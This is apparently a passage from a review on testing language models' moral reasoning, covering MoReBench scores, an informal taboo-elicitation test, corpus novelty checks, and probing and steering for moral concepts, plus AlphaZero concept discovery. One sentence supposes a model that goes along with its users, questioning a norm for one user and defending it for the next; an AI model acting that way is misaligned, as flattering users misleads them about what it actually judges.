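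### Judging the reasons for a proposal

A model can also widen its range of suggestions by adding bad ones, so someone has to judge their quality, and open moral questions have no answer key. In a survey by Snoswell and colleagues, 52 papers still compared models' judgements with a reference answer, often the majority view of paid online workers. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most difficult cases. They would rather ask whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it gives adequate reasons and treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable.

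Of the 69 papers, 33 asked models for reasons and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. None checked whether the reasons a model gave were the basis of its verdict. Researchers could test this by changing the fact a reason depends on. If a model advises the typist to go to the union because the firm has refused her a transfer, its advice, or at least its justification, should change when the firm has granted one.

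*MoReBench* (2025) is the largest attempt to score moral reasoning instead of verdicts. Fifty-three experts, most with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. A typical criterion requires the reasoning to mention a particular consideration or explain how two considerations relate to each other, and each has a weight between −3 and +3. Another model decides which criteria a piece of reasoning meets. To check that the scores didn't depend on the verdict, two groups of experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, not a significant difference, so it is possible to score reasons without rewarding one side.

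The benchmark's main results cover the reasoning that models write before they answer. The 14 models in the paper's table met an average of 81.1 per cent of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9 per cent of those on weighing considerations (the paper's text gives 77.5 and 41.5). The criteria closest to option generation cover whether the reasoning clarifies the available paths and what each would lead to. GPT-5-mini met 71.1 per cent of these and Claude Opus 4.1 only 32.3 per cent, often because it planned a balanced analysis without working out concrete steps. These figures exclude final answers, where Claude may have included those steps.

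In a separate set of 150 scenarios, prompts told models which of five ethical theories to use. Models scored highest on Kant's ethics of duty (65.9 per cent) and Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges acts by the happiness they produce (64.8). They did worse on Aristotle's ethics of character (58.0) and Gauthier's theory that morality rests on mutually beneficial agreement (56.7). *MoReBench* describes this as partiality towards the first two theories and suggests that academic writing or post-training may be the cause. But the scores measure how well models apply a theory they are given, not which one they would choose themselves. The criteria for some theories may also have been harder to meet. Measuring a preference would require asking open questions that name no theory and having readers classify the considerations in the answers. All five theories come from Western philosophy, and about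 83 per cent of the experts lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

Fixed criteria have another drawback in a search for unusual options, because a proposal that no expert anticipated earns no credit, however good it is. Snoswell and colleagues' acceptable range has a similar problem, since judges in 1800 would have put votes for women outside it. When a proposal falls outside the list or the range, judges should assess the argument for it before counting it as a mistake.

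### Asking for taboos worth questioning

Another way to look for unusual moral ideas is to ask a model for them directly. In 1850 it was taboo in America to say that there was nothing wrong with interracial relationships. Training a model to be harmless by current standards could leave it unable to question taboos, so it might miss similar errors today. In a small informal test, an experimenter told three Claude models and two OpenAI models about Casimir Liszinski, a Polish nobleman executed for atheism in 1689, and asked them for a present-day taboo that might deserve questioning. It had to be a taboo on discussing something, and one that no large group was already questioning openly. Religious taboos are now weak in the West, so the Liszinski example gives little hint of what to answer.

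Each model answered ten times, and the experimenter marked every answer as a genuine taboo, a false one or a repeat. The models often found genuine taboos, though GPT-4o did badly. One answer marked false was the idea that death is bad and people should try to abolish it, which philosophers and several religions defend openly.

The test is too small to rank the models. If a model names a taboo 10 per cent of the time, ten runs would miss it in about a third of cases. The scoring depended on one person's judgement, based partly on whether he would be comfortable posting the forbidden opinion online. He published only examples that he thought unlikely to start an argument. The models may also have been repeating lists of dangerous ideas from their training text.

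Even a perfect score would show only that a model can find taboos, because telling mistaken taboos from justified ones is a separate task. The prompt also asks for boldness, and a model that tends to go along with its users may question a norm for one user and defend it for the next. A search for taboos can miss some unpopular ideas, too, because people forbid opinions they fear others might believe but may just laugh at an idea far enough from their own. In many periods, a proposal to give women the vote would have met with more laughter than outrage, and a list of taboos from those periods would have left it out.

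### New, or only rare?

An unusual proposal may be new, or the model may have learned it from a few obscure pages. Both kinds of proposal will be rare in the model's answers, so frequency can't distinguish them. For the question of whether training data limits a model, a proposal is new if it isn't in the training corpus, even if someone has made it elsewhere.

If a model's developers have published its training corpus, researchers can search it for the model's proposals. They should search by meaning as well as for exact words, and have people read the closest passages. They can test the search by rewording rare proposals that they know are in the corpus and counting how many it finds.

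Even a good search of the corpus leaves a lot of doubt about whether a proposal is new. Suppose that 95 of 100 unusual proposals are somewhere in the corpus and that the search finds 90 per cent of those. It will miss nine or ten, so the five new proposals will make up only about a third of those it doesn't find. Specialists can reduce the number of false discoveries. A historian of the labour movement may recognise a proposal that the search missed, and a single earlier source is enough to show that it isn't new. If nobody recognises a proposal, that is weaker evidence that it is new, especially if all the readers come from one academic field or one country.

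This question is easier to study in a model trained only on historical text, because we know some of the options that people thought of later. A corpus ending in 1965 would contain the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by sex, and many descriptions of employers who sexually harass their typists. In the 1970s, American courts began to accept that such conduct could count as sex discrimination. If the model proposed that a harassed typist sue for sex discrimination, it would have connected the law to the conduct without having seen lawyers do so. Researchers would still have to check that no later text leaked into the corpus and that no earlier writer had the same idea. They should also try the case of a clerk whose employer bullies everyone equally. If the model recommends a discrimination suit to the typist but not to the clerk, it is applying the point of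 the law rather than recommending a lawsuit for every complaint.

A new proposal counts as a moral contribution only if there are good reasons for it. A model could advise the typist to play the trombone whenever her employer comes near, and that advice may not appear in any corpus, but being new doesn't make it good. The same judges should therefore rate new and familiar proposals together, without knowing which are which or whether a person or a model made them. The judges should include people who have been in the typist's position.

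## Evidence from inside the model

Tests of what a model writes or chooses can't reveal distinctions it makes internally but leaves out of its output. If a model advises the harassed typist to rest and see a doctor, it may never have distinguished her employer's conduct from ordinary courtship, or it may have made the distinction but answered about her health. Researchers who have the model's parameters can look for the distinction in the numbers it computes as it reads.

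### One concept in four steps

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is based on a theory of moral concerns, or foundations, such as care, the concern with other people's suffering. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for five of these foundations in seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They examined each model before and after post-training, for a total of fourteen versions.

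Yu and colleagues first recorded *activations*, the numbers a model computes while reading. Llama 3.1 8B processes text in 32 layers, and each layer produces 4,096 numbers for every token. The models read 242 one-sentence scenarios about care, similar sets for the other concerns, and 216 scenarios about social conventions. For example, a boy laughing at a girl who has fallen off her bicycle would belong in the care set, and a man wearing a suit to the beach would belong in the conventions set. GPT-5-mini wrote most of the scenarios, and people checked them. The researchers kept the activations at the last token of each scenario, after the model had read the whole sentence.

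The second step is to find out whether the activations differ between the two sets. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "care" if the total is high enough. Its weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Yu and colleagues found their directions by an even simpler method, subtracting one average from the other:

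v = (average for care − average for comparison) / length of that difference

Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token, with averages of (4, 3) for care and (1, −1) for conventions. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). A new sentence with activations (2, 5) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2, and one with (2, −1) scores 0.4. The care average scores 4.8 and the convention average scores −0.2, so the first sentence looks more like care and the second more like convention.

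A single direction can mix several things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. The one for the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B has about 131,000 features and uses 64 for each token. Yu and colleagues took the ten features closest to the care direction, searched 50,000 web documents for the passages that activated each one most, and had GPT-5.1 describe what those passages had in common. Some of Llama's care features responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress.

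Finally, *steering* adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see whether its behaviour changes. In the example, adding 2v to (2, −1) gives (3.2, 0.6) and raises the sentence's score from 0.4 to 2.4, just past the midpoint between the averages. If the care direction affects the model's judgements, the model should give more weight to suffering in its answers.

### How well the directions matched people's labels

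To compare the directions with human judgement, Yu and colleagues ran the models on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. Posts with a given label scored higher along the matching direction than comparison texts in all seven base models and for all five concerns. Pretraining alone was therefore enough to produce these distinctions.

The differences were modest, between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations. At the low end, a labelled text would outscore a comparison text only about 55 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. The researchers also used the layer with the largest difference for each model and concern, which makes the effect look stronger. They call the models' encoding "isomorphic to human judgment", which is much too strong for differences of this size. The labels recorded which concern a post raised, so a match with them doesn't show whether the model and the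 labellers would condemn the same acts.

Post-training had no consistent effect on the directions. It increased the separation for care by 0.35 standard deviations in Llama 3.1 8B but reduced it for all five concerns in Qwen2.5 7B. A concept that is hard to detect in a finished assistant may therefore have been easier to detect in its base model.

In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral concern, steering raised or lowered ratings on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire almost in proportion to its strength. The effects were small: for the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest steering that left general ability intact would move a rating by a little under 0.3 on the five-point scale. Steering with ten features did better than steering with the whole direction in 17 of 20 comparisons. Steering also changed answers about political views in the way psychologists would predict, with loyalty,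 authority and sanctity linked to conservatism. All these measurements came from questionnaires, so it remains unclear whether the same steering would make a model bring up suffering in ordinary advice.

### From one moral direction to several

An early result suggested that language models represent right and wrong along a single direction. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, gave BERT questions such as "Should I lie?" and found the direction along which its representations of those questions varied most. An action's score, meaning its position along that direction, had a correlation of 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students and 0.79 with those of 234 people online. The score also depended on context, with "killing time" scoring 0.4 and "killing people" scoring −1, the lowest possible.

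But eating meat scored −0.6, almost as low as stealing money, while the online participants mostly approved of it. The direction also depended on the researchers' choice of verbs, which came from sets already known to be positive, neutral or negative. With randomly chosen verbs, the correlation with people's answers became moderate or disappeared.

Later work has found several directions that overlap. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a probe for each of six moral concerns on OLMo 2 1B, using pairs of sentences on the same topic, one moral and one neutral. The average similarity between the six directions was 0.26, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Six non-moral contrasts, including tense and topic, averaged 0.013. The moral directions therefore have something in common, though it may be emotional charge rather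 than morality. Reblitz-Richardson names the control that would separate the two but did not run it.

OLMo's developers publish copies of the model saved throughout its training, so Reblitz-Richardson could track when the distinctions appeared. In the untrained model, the probes were right 51 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Accuracy reached 73 per cent after 1,000 training steps and 97 per cent after 5,000. Reblitz-Richardson trained new probes on each copy, but always by the same method and on the same sentences, so the improvement must have come from what the model learned from its corpus.

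### Whether languages share moral features

If a multilingual model used one set of moral features for every language, judgements it learned from English text could easily carry over into its Indonesian answers. Farid and colleagues found similar stated reasons across six languages, but they examined answers rather than activations. The closest internal evidence is about grammar. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) studied Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. For each grammatical concept, it compared the 32 features that mattered most in each language and found that languages shared a significant fraction of them.

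Other features are specific to one language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found many, mostly in the middle and late layers. Using these features to identify a text's language worked about as well as using a standard language-identification program, so some may respond to vocabulary and spelling rather than to anything cultural.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes whether a moral steering direction taken from English text works in another language as an open question. Researchers could test this by finding a direction for care in English and adding it while the model answers in Indonesian. Features shared across languages could also indicate a problem. If stories about *malu* and private embarrassment activated exactly the same features, the model would have merged two concepts that Indonesian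 speakers keep apart, and its fluent Indonesian could hide this.

### Present but unspoken

These methods are most useful for telling whether a model lacks a concept or has it but didn't use it. Suppose a model trained on text from before 1970 advises the typist to rest. Researchers could write 100 pairs of stories without any modern terms. In one story of each pair, an employer pesters a typist who depends on him for her job, and in the other, two clerks court by mutual choice. The researchers would train a probe on 70 pairs and test it on the remaining 30, then on a long story in which the employer's conduct is one detail among many.

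If the probe classified the long story correctly just before the model began its advice, the information was available but the model didn't write about it. The researchers would then add the probe's direction to the model's activations and ask for advice again. If the new advice mentioned the employer's conduct, but adding a random direction of the same size or a direction for general unpleasantness didn't have that effect, the model would have had the concept but not used it in its original advice.

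In the graded concept test, examples in the prompt may teach the model the distinction on the spot. Training a probe avoids this because it changes neither the model nor its prompt, but the probe may learn the distinction instead. If the activations separately record that a man touches a woman, that he employs her and that she has asked to move, a probe could combine these facts into a distinction the model never draws. Researchers should therefore also train probes on arbitrary combinations of facts from the same stories. If those probes do just as well, the harassment probe's success is weak evidence that the model has the concept.

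### What probes and features can miss

A model may compute a distinction without ever using it to answer. Steering, which adds the direction representing the distinction to the model's activations, can show that the direction is able to change answers. But strong steering can produce activations that no real text would, so it doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. A better test is to remove the direction and check whether ordinary answers change.

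A researcher who trains six probes for six moral concerns will get six directions, whether or not the model divides morality that way. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped the activations of OLMo 2 7B without using labels for the concerns, the groups hardly matched the six concerns (0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). This weakens Yu and colleagues' claim that separate directions support the theory that human morality has several distinct foundations.

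The direction found also depends on the choice of examples. Reblitz-Richardson found a second care direction using a published set of scenarios, and its similarity to the first was only 0.19. That is far above chance for lists of 4,096 numbers, but it means that two reasonable sets of examples for "care" produced largely different directions. Sparse autoencoders learn features without labels, but someone still has to describe those features in existing words, and GPT-5.1 might well describe a feature for malu as "embarrassment".

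Failing to find a feature for a concept is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. A linear probe will miss a concept that the model stores nonlinearly, and a sparse autoencoder may have no feature for a rare one. Researchers may also look in the wrong layer, since the best layer varies by model. Llama's features matched the moral directions best around layers 15 to 19, while Qwen2.5 7B's features matched them best in early and late layers.

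Some searches for moral concepts inside a model could not have produced convincing evidence, whatever the model contained. Moral Foundations Theory puts care, fairness and liberty in one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity in another, and Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this grouping. But there are only ten ways to split six items into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would arise by chance one time in ten. Before concluding that a concept is missing, researchers should check that the same method can find an equally subtle and rare concept that the model is known to use.

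### Finding concepts that people have no words for

The best example of a search that doesn't start from human labels comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev et al., 2025) then looked for concepts that human players lacked.

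They selected positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which suggested that the stronger one had learned something recently. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with inferior lines it had considered. They looked for a direction, with as few non-zero entries as possible, along which the chosen line scored higher at each step. This produced many candidates, and two tests reduced the number:

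- *Can another player learn it?* They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on new ones. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
- *Is it new?* They checked whether they could rebuild the direction more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. This eliminated another 27.1 per cent of those left.

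Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions without any verbal explanation, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts and got worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small weakness near the enemy king, which later makes it worth giving up the queen for two lesser pieces. In another puzzle on the same concept, a grandmaster called a move useful but said the pawn advance it prepared was "not natural".

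The grandmasters may have improved partly because the first puzzles prompted them to look for strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. A comparison group that studied unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games could have helped test this. The researchers used this control with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions, but not with the grandmasters.

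AlphaZero learned its new concepts from winning and losing, without a human corpus to limit it, so its success doesn't suggest that a language model also contains unknown moral concepts. The method could still help find any that exist. Researchers could compare advice a model prefers with advice it rejects, look for a direction in the model's activations that separates the two, and show people examples without naming the concept. If people then sorted new cases as the model did, they would have learned a real distinction.

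### What could replace the game result

They would still not know whether the distinction mattered morally. The grandmasters' scores measured agreement with AlphaZero, and this counted as learning only because game results had already shown that AlphaZero played better than any human. A sceptical grandmaster could also play on from a puzzle and see who won. Ethics has no equivalent of game results or a proof checker. For example, a direction might separate complaints that would embarrass a firm from those that wouldn't. People could learn this distinction and lawyers might find it useful, but it would be a poor guide to which complaints were justified.

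Two checks could serve as partial substitutes. A concept that picks out a real kind of mistreatment should help predict things people already care about, such as who falls ill or leaves a job without having another. The people affected could also say whether the examples helped them make sense of their own experience, as the discussions at Cornell did for the women there. Both checks would work better for concepts about harm to identifiable people than for a concept about what the living owe to the dead.

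Researchers could test the search method by applying it to a model trained on text from before 1970. Without telling the people who interpret the results what to look for, they would count how many of the candidates match moral concepts that people named later. If several did and few of the others were nonsense, candidates from a current model would deserve serious attention. This test uses later history in place of a game result, and it assumes that people were right to adopt those concepts.
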